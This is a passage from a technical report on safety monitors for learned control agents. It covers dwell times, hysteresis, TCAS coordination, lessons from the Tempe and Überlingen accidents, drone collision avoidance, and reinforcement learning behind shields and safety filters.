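One remedy is a minimum dwell time, a period for which the trusted controller must stay in charge. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, use it on a small robot that delivers parcels. The robot has a learned controller and a conventional one that steers towards a point farther along the path. It travels at up to 1 metre a second on a pavement about 2 metres wide, and it must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The learned controller may drive only if

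x′ is in X, and t ≥ t₀ + T

Here x′ is the predicted next state, and X is the region in which the conventional controller can keep the robot stable and within its limits. The conventional controller last took over at time t₀, and T is the dwell time. Jäger and colleagues explain that switching too often can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable alone. A less strict version of the dwell-time requirement allows some quick switches as long as the average time between switches is long enough. They report that in simulation their controller kept the robot safe and performed about as well as established methods, and that preliminary field tests support these results.

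The tank's ten-minute shutdown is also a dwell time. If the agent never fills faster than a net 5 points a minute, the level is below 100 when the inlet closes and falls by 20 points before it reopens, so the agent always regains control of the tank at a level below 80. If the outlet is blocked, though, a fixed period can end before the level has fallen.

A return rule based on the state avoids that mistake. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) uses a number V that measures how far the system is from its target state, with V equal to c at the edge of the trusted controller's safe region. The agent gets control back only when

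V ≤ αc

With α at 0.5, for example, V must fall to half its value at the edge. The gap between the conditions for taking and returning control is called hysteresis. A household thermostat also has hysteresis, which keeps it from switching on and off repeatedly around a single temperature.

Phan and colleagues offer two rules for returning control to the agent. The first returns control when the state is far enough from the switching boundary. The second simulates the agent for a set number of steps and returns control if no switch would occur in that time. In their experiments, the exact distance or number of steps made little difference. They argue that the choice does not affect safety, since the forward rule still checks every action after the agent regains control. That holds if the recoverable region is correct, but a poor return rule could still wear out a valve or repeatedly interrupt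 the task.

An installed monitor's rule for returning control is as fixed as its trip point, but engineers can add a stricter rule for the agent. After a trip, the plant's old controller could run the tank until the level had been steady for a while before returning control to the agent. The agent also needs a signal that a trip is in progress. Otherwise it may resume with the request that caused the trip, and the trips and restarts can repeat endlessly.

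### Taking over without blocking the task for ever

A safety controller can keep a system safe but prevent it from ever finishing its work. In *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, Sprague and Ögren (2018) prove that this cannot happen under certain conditions. A behaviour tree arranges a controller's tasks by priority. The program runs through the tree many times a second, starting each time with the most important check.

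The tree has three levels. If the system is too close to danger, an emergency controller acts. If the system is safe but the learned controller has used up its allotted time, a conventional controller performs the task. The learned controller acts only when neither condition applies.

The proof requires the emergency controller to avoid the danger and move the system far enough from it before returning control. No other controller may move the system across the safety margin in a single step. The conventional controller must be able to reach the goal in a limited time without coming close enough to danger to trigger the emergency controller again.

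Sprague and Ögren first prove the result for an emergency controller that stops acting exactly where the conventional one can finish the job. They point out that such a perfect match is hard to achieve and to verify, so they also prove a version with hysteresis. It needs three regions, each inside the next:

- the states to which the emergency controller brings the system before it lets go;
- the states from which the conventional controller can reach the goal undisturbed, together with the goal itself;
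- the states in which the emergency controller, once it has let go, leaves the others alone.

In the tank, suppose the goal is a level of 85. The monitor restarts the inlet below 80 and does not trip below 90. The old controller can reach 85 from any level below 88, but above that its slow valve carries the level past 90. The three regions are then the levels below 80, below 88 and below 90, and they fit inside one another. (From the strip between 88 and 90, the level must go on to trip the monitor within a limited time rather than hover there, which the slow valve ensures.)

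If the agent fails to reach 85 within, say, an hour, the old controller takes over and completes the task, so the agent can delay completion by that hour but cannot prevent it. If the goal were 92, the monitor would always trip before the tank reached it. If the monitor restarted the inlet at 89, the old controller would take over a tank that was about to trip the monitor again.

The result gives engineers at a plant with a fixed monitor something definite to check. They can't change when the monitor takes or releases control, but they can often improve the old controller or choose a different goal. The guarantee covers only reaching a goal once. For a process that runs continuously, they would need to apply the time limit to each batch or change of set point, and show separately that the process stays near its goal afterwards.

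### The Tempe crash

In 2018 a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had equipped with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off at the time. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

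Volvo had built the car with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both worked when a person was driving but switched off automatically when Uber's system took over. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between their commands if both systems sent one to brake.

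On the evening of 18 March a woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

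Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. It assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system in the crash | Volvo's system in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her and labels her a vehicle | |
| 2.5 | Predicts a bicycle travelling in the next lane | Warns the driver |
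| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | |
| 1.4 | | Starts emergency braking |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second | |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |

The real car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour. In the simulation, braking avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations, because the slower car gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour.

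Those results probably show the system at its best. Volvo's pedestrian braking worked at speeds up to 43 miles an hour, and the car was travelling at nearly 44 when the simulated brakes came on, so this case was at the edge of the system's range. An independent test cited by the NTSB offers some support. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the same model of car at the correct speed with a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

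Uber's one-second delay was also an arbitration rule. The company was worried about false alarms, so its system waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the system then calculated that its maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision, it did not use that braking to make the collision less severe. Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but she was watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond.

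Both reasons for switching off Volvo's system had merit. Without a rule for which system's braking command took priority, the car could have behaved in ways nobody had tested. But the NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it, and that Uber's own system was in some respects less able to avoid collisions than Volvo's.

### The repair, and what it leaves open

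Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour. Volvo's warning and emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's system drove. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and had worked with Volvo on a priority rule for the brakes. It had also removed the one-second delay and allowed braking that could only make a crash less severe. It reported no increase in false emergency stops, but tests at 25 miles an hour are weak evidence of how often they would occur at 45.

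Most of this repair would work with a monitor that cannot be changed, because Uber altered its own radars and software. Adding a rule for conflicts to the brakes still required Volvo's cooperation, which an engineer with a sealed brake module might not get.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which system gets priority depends on the circumstances at the time. This may be better than always following the harder braking command, because hard braking can be wrong when a car is steering around an obstacle or another car is close behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although NTSB does not say how many followed sudden braking.

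A priority rule that depends on circumstances is harder to verify, because engineers must test each circumstance and the boundaries between them. It also needs information about those circumstances. If that information comes from the agent's perception, an agent that mistakes a pedestrian for a bicycle in the next lane could also stop the brakes from responding to the monitor. The rule would need separate sensors, or a default in favour of the monitor whenever the two systems detect different things.

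Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot uses a single test instead. Its conventional controller takes over whenever the predicted state leaves the safe region. This test is much easier to check, but the robot moves at walking pace and the test concerns its distance from a known path. A car at 45 miles an hour has to predict what other people will do, and its emergency braking may have only a second or two to act.

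## Cooperating with a fixed safety system on another vehicle

Engineers can put a limiter, a second valve or a priority rule between an agent and a monitor that share a machine, but when the monitor is on someone else's vehicle, they can control only what their own vehicle does. For example, a drone flown by an agent will meet airliners whose collision-avoidance systems the drone's makers did not design and may not alter, and a self-driving car will pull out in front of cars that brake automatically.

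### A teammate that nobody can change

Ad hoc teamwork means acting well with teammates that somebody else designed, without a chance to agree on a plan first. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged their field to build an agent that could do this. One of their examples is strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist without knowing who has a phone or can give first aid. Another is a trading program that must work with "legacy agents that can no longer be altered".

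If a teammate follows a fixed strategy, they write, the agent should learn that strategy and choose the best response to it, which can take some thought. In one of their examples, two players take turns on a gambling machine with three arms. The first player knows each arm's average payout. The second does not, cannot reach the best arm, and always pulls whichever of the other two has paid best so far. The first player may do well to pull a poorer arm sometimes, because the second learns from the result and chooses better afterwards. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2013), in *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate*, later studied other ways for an agent to lead its teammate towards the best joint result.

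A fixed-logic safety system cannot learn, so this kind of teaching does not work on it. The agent can influence it only through what it measures at that moment, such as the agent's position and speed. But the agent may not have to discover the system's rules by trial and error, because international standards set out many of them. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), the United Nations aviation agency's revision of its standard for collision-avoidance systems, also specifies a code that aircraft include in their radio replies to indicate whether they have such a system running and whether it can recommend manoeuvres.

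The consequences of a wrong guess are also different. Stone and colleagues propose comparing two agents by substituting each into many teams and adding up the scores. If a completed flight scores 1 and a collision scores 0, an agent that collides once in 10,000 flights loses only 0.01 percent of its score, so it could outscore a safer agent that sometimes turns back. Engineers who use such a test for aircraft would have to count collisions separately.

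### How TCAS decides when to act

Large transport aircraft around the world must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to measure their distance, direction and altitude, so it cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder. According to *Interoperability of Horizontal and Vertical Resolution Advisories* (Londner, 2015), TCAS then projects their motion in a straight line and applies a large set of hand-written rules.

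The basic measure of danger is the time until the two aircraft meet,

τ = r / c

where r is the distance between them and c is the speed at which they are closing. Two aircraft 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 400 knots have 36 seconds. The formula fails for aircraft flying almost side by side. If they are half a mile apart and closing at 10 knots, τ is three minutes, yet a sudden turn by either one could cause a collision within seconds. Thipphavong, Cone and Lee (2017), in *Ensuring Interoperability between UAS Detect-and-Avoid and Manned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, describe the correction that TCAS uses:

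τ′ = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

Here D is a minimum distance, and τ′ counts as zero whenever the aircraft are closer than D. The values depend on the airliner's altitude:

| Airliner's altitude (feet) | Acts when τ′ falls to | D (nautical miles) | Calls for a manoeuvre if the predicted vertical gap is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 15 seconds | 0.20 | 300 feet |
| 5,000–10,000 | 25 seconds | 0.55 | 350 feet |
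| 20,000–42,000 | 35 seconds | 1.10 | 600 feet |

TCAS also checks whether the aircraft are close in altitude or soon will be. If both the distance and altitude tests indicate danger, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction to the pilot. The advisory may be to climb or descend, usually at 1,500 feet a minute or more, or only to avoid climbing or descending. Resolution advisories never include turns. The pilot should respond within five seconds.

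### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

If two aircraft both have TCAS, both systems could issue climb advisories, and the aircraft might still collide. To prevent this, each system sends the other a restriction. When one system selects a climb, it transmits "do not pass above", and the other may then select only advisories that take its aircraft below. Londner calls this active coordination, because each aircraft can restrict the other.

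The directions first chosen may turn out badly, for example because one aircraft was already descending fast. TCAS can then reverse its advisory, but the two aircraft must not both reverse independently. ICAO's standard prevents this by using the 24-bit address that identifies each aircraft. In TCAS, the aircraft with the lower address may reverse at any time, while the other reverses only to comply with the first. The address doesn't indicate which aircraft is better placed to manoeuvre, but the rule works because both systems contain it before they meet.

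The standard also allows a system to reverse its advisory for lack of predicted separation only once per threat. An agent that changed direction twice during an encounter could therefore leave the airliner with an advisory in the wrong direction and no further reversal available.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger aircraft and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft, each with a working TCAS, were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) recounts that, almost simultaneously, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Swiss air traffic controller told them to descend quickly because of crossing traffic.

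The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. One of them pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. When the controller repeated the instruction to descend 14 seconds later, the crew acknowledged it and followed it rather than TCAS. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet near Überlingen. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), records 71 deaths.

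The two TCAS units coordinated correctly and chose compatible directions, but the controller, who was not part of that exchange, undid it with an instruction to descend. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* reports that the investigators blamed both the controller, who was alone on duty, and the Tupolev's pilots. The rules were also at fault. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that BFU found ICAO's procedures for responding to advisories ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

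International procedures now give the advisory priority over a controller's instruction. According to Rorie and Fern's *An Interoperability Concept for Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Systems*, the pilot must comply immediately unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. The pilot informs the controller afterwards.

An agent flying an aircraft with TCAS would need the same order of priority built in, ranking TCAS advisories above both its own plan and instructions from the ground. The accident raises a different problem for an agent flying near such an aircraft. The agent may know exactly which advisory TCAS will issue and still mispredict what the airliner does, because a person has to carry out the advisory.

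TCAS used to have a similar limitation. Under ICAO's standard, systems installed since 2014 must check whether their own aircraft is following the advisory and, if it is not, use its actual vertical speed instead of assuming that it will comply. In a repeat of Überlingen, the Tupolev's system could then account for the descent and revise its advice.

### A drone that climbs at the wrong moment

Both aircraft at Überlingen had the same safety system. Londner, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, studied what happens when a newly introduced aircraft has a different one. Many drone systems avoid collisions by turning left or right, which leaves the drone free to climb or descend during the turn. TCAS does not account for these altitude changes, because it bases its advice largely on a straight-line prediction of the other aircraft's altitude.

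A drone could do this without any fault. Suppose it is climbing slowly near its maximum altitude while an airliner descends towards it. TCAS tells the airliner to keep descending and pass below the drone, but the drone's own system tells it to turn. The drone cannot turn at that height without losing altitude, so it begins to descend too, and the advice to the airliner no longer works.

Londner simulated several million encounters between a drone and an aircraft with a pilot on board. The piloted aircraft had either TCAS or ACAS Xa, a newer system intended to replace it. The drone used the turning advice from ACAS Xu, a related system for unmanned aircraft. Londner drew the encounters from a statistical model based on American radar data from 2007 and 2008.

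The simulated drone behaved almost as badly as possible. When its system first advised a turn, the drone did not turn and instead changed its vertical speed towards the path the airliner was about to take. Londner found that path in advance by simulating the airliner against an aircraft without a collision-avoidance system. The change ranged from zero to 1,500 feet a minute, and the drone's maximum vertical speed was 500, 1,000 or 1,500 feet a minute. Both aircraft took five seconds to respond to a first advisory and three seconds for later ones.

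In one encounter that Londner describes, the two aircraft approach almost head-on:

1. Thirteen seconds into the simulation, the drone's system tells it to turn. It flies straight on.
2. Five seconds later, it increases its climb to 1,500 feet a minute.
3. The airliner's TCAS has called for a climb, so both aircraft are now climbing.
4. They pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which is the definition of a near mid-air collision.

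The main measure in the study is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision, with advisories) / P(near collision, without advisories)

A ratio of 1 would mean that the system made no difference. Londner first measured the ratio for encounters with an ordinary aircraft that had a transponder but received no advisories of its own. This baseline was 0.030 for TCAS and 0.014 for ACAS Xa, so for every 1,000 near collisions that would occur without advisories, about 30 would occur with TCAS and 14 with ACAS Xa.

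| Drone's behaviour | Risk with TCAS on the airliner | Risk with ACAS Xa on the airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Changes vertical speed by 500 feet a minute or less, no turn | No higher than baseline | No higher, except when the drone could climb or descend at 1,500 |
| Changes it by more than 500, no turn | Above baseline | Above baseline, but below that of TCAS |
| Turns as advised while changing vertical speed | Below baseline, except when both the limit and the change were 1,500 | Below baseline |
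| Yields to the airliner's advisory, no turn | Below baseline | Below baseline |

A change of 500 feet a minute is tolerable, probably because the airliner can still climb away from the drone. With 25 seconds of warning and five seconds for the pilot to respond, an airliner climbing at 1,500 feet a minute rises 500 feet before the aircraft meet. If the drone climbs at 500 feet a minute over the same time, the airliner still gains about 330 feet of vertical separation. It gains none if the drone also climbs at 1,500 feet a minute.

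The figure of 500 is not a universal safety limit, and Londner cautions that the results apply only to the systems and baselines in the study. Londner capped the drone's vertical speed, but the other aircraft in the baseline encounters had no special limit, so part of the drone's good result may come from climbing and descending slowly. Londner also gave the drone perfect information about the other aircraft.

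Timing also affects the danger, which is greatest when the drone changes its vertical speed at about the same time as TCAS acts. If the drone does so well before, TCAS can take the change into account. If it does so long afterwards, the airliner has probably already avoided the drone. With the drone's limit and change both at 1,500 feet a minute, TCAS issued its first advisory an average of 7.0 seconds after the drone's system did, but an average of 2.7 seconds after in the encounters that ended in a near collision.

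The most dangerous moment differed between TCAS and ACAS Xa. Some near collisions with ACAS Xa also came from its unwanted tendency to reverse its advice, which Londner expected later versions to correct. The drone in the study always acted when its own system first issued an advisory, so a drone that deliberately chose when to act might do more harm than the study's worst case.

### Making only the newcomer yield

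The last row of the table describes responsive coordination, in which only the airliner restricts the other aircraft. Whenever the airliner's system issued an advisory, the simulated drone behaved as if it had received "do not climb" or "do not descend", whichever kept it out of the airliner's way. This restriction took priority over any other change in the drone's vertical speed.

In the head-on encounter, the drone therefore levels off when TCAS tells the airliner to climb, and the near collision does not happen. Responsive coordination brought the risk below the baseline for every vertical speed Londner tried, even though the drone still did not turn. In one setting, with the limit and the change both at 500 feet a minute, the risk with TCAS was no lower than without coordination, but the difference may be due to chance.

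This suits a fixed monitor because only the drone's makers have to adapt. The airliner's system keeps its full choice of advisories and needs no new rules for drones. But the drone has to find out which direction the airliner has chosen. A system that coordinates directly receives the restriction by radio. An aircraft with an active advisory also broadcasts it. According to ICAO, most older systems do so only about every 8 seconds, while the newer ACAS X does so every second. A drone that relied on the broadcast and missed one message could lose about a third of a 25-second warning.

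The drone could instead predict the advisory by running a copy of the published TCAS logic, much as Londner's simulation did. This can help it plan ahead, but the prediction could be wrong because the drone's measurements would differ slightly from the airliner's. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, a small difference could change the advisory from a climb to a descent. If the prediction contradicts the actual message, the drone should follow the message.

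### Holding still before the airliner reacts

A drone may not receive the airliner's restriction in time, or at all. Engineers in the United States therefore wanted the drone to limit its vertical manoeuvres before the airliner's TCAS could issue an advisory. Thipphavong and colleagues at NASA worked out where that limit should begin.

The limit applies to the advice a drone's detect-and-avoid system gives its remote pilot. This system normally suggests headings and altitudes that keep the drone at a comfortable distance from other traffic. Inside the restricted region, it may not suggest a new altitude, or a vertical speed that differs from the current one by more than 500 feet a minute. NASA's paper traces the restriction to Londner's results.

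The region had to include every situation in which TCAS might act. But if it were too large, the drone would lose useful options while the other aircraft was still far away. Thipphavong and colleagues tested three definitions of the region on 1.3 million simulated encounters, about 343,000 of which triggered a TCAS advisory.

The draft definition required the aircraft to be close horizontally, to be about to reach the same altitude, and to be near each other in altitude when they met. This missed some obvious dangers. If both aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, the time until they reach the same altitude is undefined, so the second condition fails even when they are heading straight at each other. In 16.5 percent of the encounters with an advisory, the drone never entered the defined region, and in another 6.2 percent it entered only after TCAS had acted.

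The definition they recommended needs only one vertical condition. It restricts the drone when

τ′ < 50 seconds, and either the time to equal altitude < 50 seconds or the vertical gap < 800 feet

The 50 seconds are the longest TCAS warning time, 35 seconds, plus 15 seconds for the pilot to respond and for TCAS to track altitude. In the simulations, no advisory came before the drone had entered this region. The restriction also rarely took effect too soon. In 95 percent of the encounters in which the drone's own system issued an urgent warning, the warning came before the restriction. The American standards committee for drone detect-and-avoid systems accepted the definition in 2016.

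The simulated aircraft had perfect sensors, held their courses and met near 5,000 feet. Real measurements would be less exact, and TCAS acts earlier at higher altitudes, although the committee chose thresholds large enough for those altitudes. The first definition is a useful warning for anyone designing an agent around a fixed monitor, because it missed more than a fifth of the cases in which the monitor would act, even though each of its conditions sounded sensible.

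### When the drone carries TCAS as well

Some large drones may have both a detect-and-avoid system and TCAS. Rorie and Fern, also at NASA, describe how the two could contradict each other. The detect-and-avoid system might advise a climb, and TCAS could then order a descent seconds later. This would confuse the pilot and violate the assumption in the TCAS logic that its own aircraft has not begun a vertical manoeuvre before TCAS issues its advisory.

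Specialists from industry and government agreed that the drone's system must not weaken TCAS, which regulators had already certified and airlines widely used, so they made the drone's system give way to it. If the other aircraft has a transponder, the drone's system does not suggest a climb or descent to restore a lost safe distance. While a TCAS advisory requiring a manoeuvre is in force, the drone's system gives no vertical guidance.

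Ten pilots tested these rules in a simulator. According to Rorie's conference presentation of the same title, the pilots followed 225 of 235 TCAS advisories (96 percent) and took an average of 3.6 seconds to send the first command to the aircraft. When the other aircraft flew steadily, the drone's own system nearly always kept it far enough away, and only one of 240 encounters led to a TCAS advisory. Good early avoidance therefore also reduces how often the older system has to act.

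When pilots did not comply, the usual reason was apparently that they knew of a second aircraft in the direction TCAS advised. TCAS could not detect this aircraft because it had no transponder, but the drone's radar could. An agent with better sensors than the monitor would face the same dilemma. Many pilots followed the vertical advisory and also turned, which avoided the second aircraft without contradicting TCAS.

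Rorie notes that the pilots had no other work and faced a conflict about every four minutes, so they probably performed better than they would in ordinary flight. The test is also weak evidence about a learned agent, which might respond faster but would comply only if its designers had made the rule binding.

### From TCAS to ACAS X

The American aviation regulator began formal research on a successor to TCAS in 2009, partly because engineers found the old rules hard to modify. The successor, ACAS X, replaces the hand-written rules with a table of the best actions, which a computer calculates in advance using a model of how aircraft are likely to move. Londner's results suggest that this helps the system cope better with an aircraft that behaves unexpectedly.

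The family has a version for each type of use:

| Version | Intended use |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Large commercial aircraft |
| ACAS Xo | Special cases, such as approaches to parallel runways |
| ACAS Xu | Large drones |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and other rotorcraft, with or without a pilot on board |

International standards have accepted ACAS Xa and Xo as alternatives to TCAS since November 2022. ICAO reports that simulations predicted fewer unnecessary alerts and about 20 percent fewer near collisions with ACAS Xa than with the current TCAS. Airlines do not have to replace TCAS, so in 2026 a drone may meet aircraft using either system. The drone must stay compatible with both, even though Londner found that they are vulnerable at different moments.

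With the newer versions, the other aircraft also has more to predict. Rorie and Smith's *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* describes advisories to turn, to climb or descend, or to do both at once. In the flight tests over Long Island Sound, software could fly these manoeuvres automatically. The pilots never overrode an advisory in the 33 planned tests, although they judged several unacceptable. In an earlier simulator study, pilots overrode advisories fairly often, usually because of nearby terrain or because levelling off did not seem to give enough separation.

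With automatic execution, a nearby agent would no longer have to guess whether a pilot will obey. However, the tests did not examine coordination, because the second helicopter did not have ACAS Xr and was not supposed to avoid the first. ACAS Xr was also still in development at the time. Researchers have compressed the ACAS Xu table into neural networks, and others have produced formal proofs about parts of ACAS X.

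### Staying predictable, and when that is not enough

An agent that shares space with a fixed safety system should move in ways the system can predict. It should make any large manoeuvre before the system selects a response. Once the system has acted, the agent should yield or move in a direction the system leaves free, as the pilots did when they turned.

Predictability helps only if the other system can detect the agent. TCAS will not avoid a drone without a transponder, so that drone must do all the avoiding itself. Steady flight could also be wrong if the other crew ignores its TCAS advisory, as at Überlingen. The agent then has to respond to what the other aircraft is doing, while still obeying any restriction it has received itself.

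Road vehicles have a harder version of the problem, because a car's emergency braking does not usually coordinate with the car in front. Suppose a car's system brakes when the gap divided by the closing speed falls to 1.4 seconds, and an agent pulls in 12 metres ahead, travelling 5 metres per second slower. That leaves 2.4 seconds. If the agent then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the other car's system triggers about 0.4 seconds later. It calculates that 1.4 seconds remain, but a collision is only 1.0 second away because the agent is still slowing down. The agent could avoid this by matching the other car's speed before pulling in, or by waiting for a larger gap.

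## Training an agent within the monitor's limits

An agent trained among cars that brake automatically could learn to match another car's speed before pulling in. Engineers can prepare an agent for a monitor on its own equipment in the same way, by running the monitor or a copy of it while the agent learns. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent behind an ideal monitor can eventually do as well as the best policy that never risks the hazard. Many researchers have expected training with a monitor to reduce performance, since every override takes an option away from the agent. Installed monitors are seldom ideal, so engineers need to know which parts of the proof still hold for a real one.

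### Shields

Alshiekh and colleagues set out much of the reasoning in their 2017 work on shields, the computed safety layers described earlier. An installed monitor that overrides the agent resembles their post-posed shield, which corrects unsafe choices. Engineers could also build the monitor's rules into the agent's software. This would add the other kind, a preemptive shield, which offers the agent only safe actions, so it would never propose an action the monitor would block.

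One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again. A computer finds such rules by treating the problem as a game in which the flows are always the worst possible. The shield allows every action after which the controller can still avoid a violation.

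Reinforcement learning normally assumes a Markov decision process, in which the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Alshiekh and colleagues merge the tank and the shield into one such process. Each merged state combines the water level with the shield's memory, such as how long ago the valve last switched. The merged process either omits unsafe actions or makes them lead to the same states as their replacements.

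The result is still an ordinary decision process, so a learning algorithm that converges to a best policy on such processes also converges to one with the shield in place. This argument requires that the shield choose replacements by a rule that doesn't change over time and that the agent be able to observe the shield's memory.

In their simulated tank, two standard algorithms found the best policy with or without the shield, but much sooner with it. Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, used fixed written rules to override unsafe moves in five simple video games. Their agents learned faster and scored higher than the same algorithm without the rules. Nikonova and colleagues concede that the highest possible score might in theory require an unsafe action. A fair test of how much a monitor hurts performance therefore compares the agent with the best safe policy, not the best policy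 overall.

### The filtered decision process

Oh and colleagues make that comparison exact. They treat the monitor, which they call a safety filter, as part of the agent's environment. If the state is s and the agent proposes action a, the filter executes φ(s, a). Both the next state and the reward depend on the executed action:

next state ~ P( · | s, φ(s, a)), reward = r(s, φ(s, a))

This is the filtered decision process. The agent needs no information about the filter. From the agent's perspective, some actions have the same effect as others.

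Let A_safe(s) be the set of actions that keep the system in the safe set whatever happens next. A perfect filter has two properties in every state of the safe set:

1. φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposed action a.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

It blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one alone, so it is the ideal case of a permissive monitor. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that every training run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the process and the filter do not change over time. It then makes three claims:

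- **Safe learning:** the system never leaves the safe set during training, whatever the algorithm proposes.
- **Convergence:** an algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one.
- **Optimality:** a policy that is best in the filtered process, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best safe policy.

The agent is safe while it learns for the same reason that the Simplex guarantee holds. Its learning converges, as it does with shields, because the process filtered by the monitor is still an ordinary decision process with fixed rules.

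A small example illustrates optimality. Suppose a state offers two safe actions, worth 8 and 10 in the long run, and an unsafe one that would be worth 12. The filter replaces the unsafe action with the one worth 8. The agent's three possible proposals are then worth 8, 10 and 8, so it chooses 10. The best safe action is always available because the filter never alters a safe action.

The proof applies this to every state at once. Let V(s) be the most that an agent can earn from state s on, and let E V(s′) be its expected value at the next state. Then

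V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ] = max over b in A_safe(s) of [ r(s, b) + γ E V(s′) ]

The two maxima are equal because the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Since γ is below 1, only one function V satisfies the equation, so the filtered problem and the safe problem have the same best value. Similarly, a policy within ε of the best in the filtered process is within ε of the best safe policy when its actions pass through the filter.

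The theorem does not guarantee fast learning or few interventions. If the filter in the example had replaced the unsafe action with the one worth 10, the agent would have had no reason to prefer the safe proposal. It could have kept proposing the unsafe action forever, and the monitor would have had to intervene each time.

### What the experiments found

Oh and colleagues tested the theory in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In one task, a small wheeled robot had to reach a goal without touching four pillars. In the other, it had to circle a track as fast as possible. In both, it had to stay inside a square wall. They trained each method five times from different random starts and compared the methods after 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

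Nobody can compute a perfect filter for a robot with at least 40 sensor values, so the team trained a neural network to steer away from danger and built two filters from it. The first, a look-ahead filter, simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of evasive driving, and allows the action only if the robot can reach a safe stop. The second uses the network's estimate of whether the state is safe.

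The robot committed no violations in any run with the look-ahead filter. With the estimate-based filter, it committed some, but fewer than with either of two unfiltered methods. Agents trained with the filters matched or beat the unfiltered ones on both tasks. On the circle task, agents also learned clearly faster with the look-ahead filter, probably because the fastest driving brings the robot close to the wall and the filter prevented crashes that would have wasted time.

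The figure of zero excludes the training of the safety network, which took 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the tasks. The team also tuned the threshold of the estimate-based filter for each task. An installed monitor needs no such training, but engineers cannot tune it to suit the agent. *FAITH* (2026), which also trains an agent through a learned filter and leaves safety out of the task reward, cautions that its result for an ideal filter may not hold for the approximate one it uses.

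### When the monitor acts too early or too late

The monitor on the report's main tank trips at 90 percent, which is earlier than a perfect filter would act. A permissive monitor would let the agent hold the level at 99 percent by matching the inflow to the outflow, but with the installed monitor the agent can only hold it just under 90. If the plant's earnings are proportional to the steady level, it earns about 9 percent less. More training cannot recover this loss, because the agent can converge only to the best policy that this monitor permits.

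*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) similarly argues that when a device corrects a learning agent's commands, the agent's eventual performance depends heavily on the size of the safe region the designers have calculated. In the paper's cruise-control example, the calculation assumes that the car ahead never accelerates or brakes at more than 1.5 metres per second squared. Allowing for harder braking would shrink the safe region and force the agent to follow at a greater distance.

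Learning is not safe if the monitor acts too late. An agent that tries a net rise of 6 points a minute will sometimes overflow the tank, as in the earlier example. An overflow in simulation does no damage, but the agent may learn to cause overflows unless the reward penalizes them. The limiter described earlier would make learning safe again, under the same conditions.

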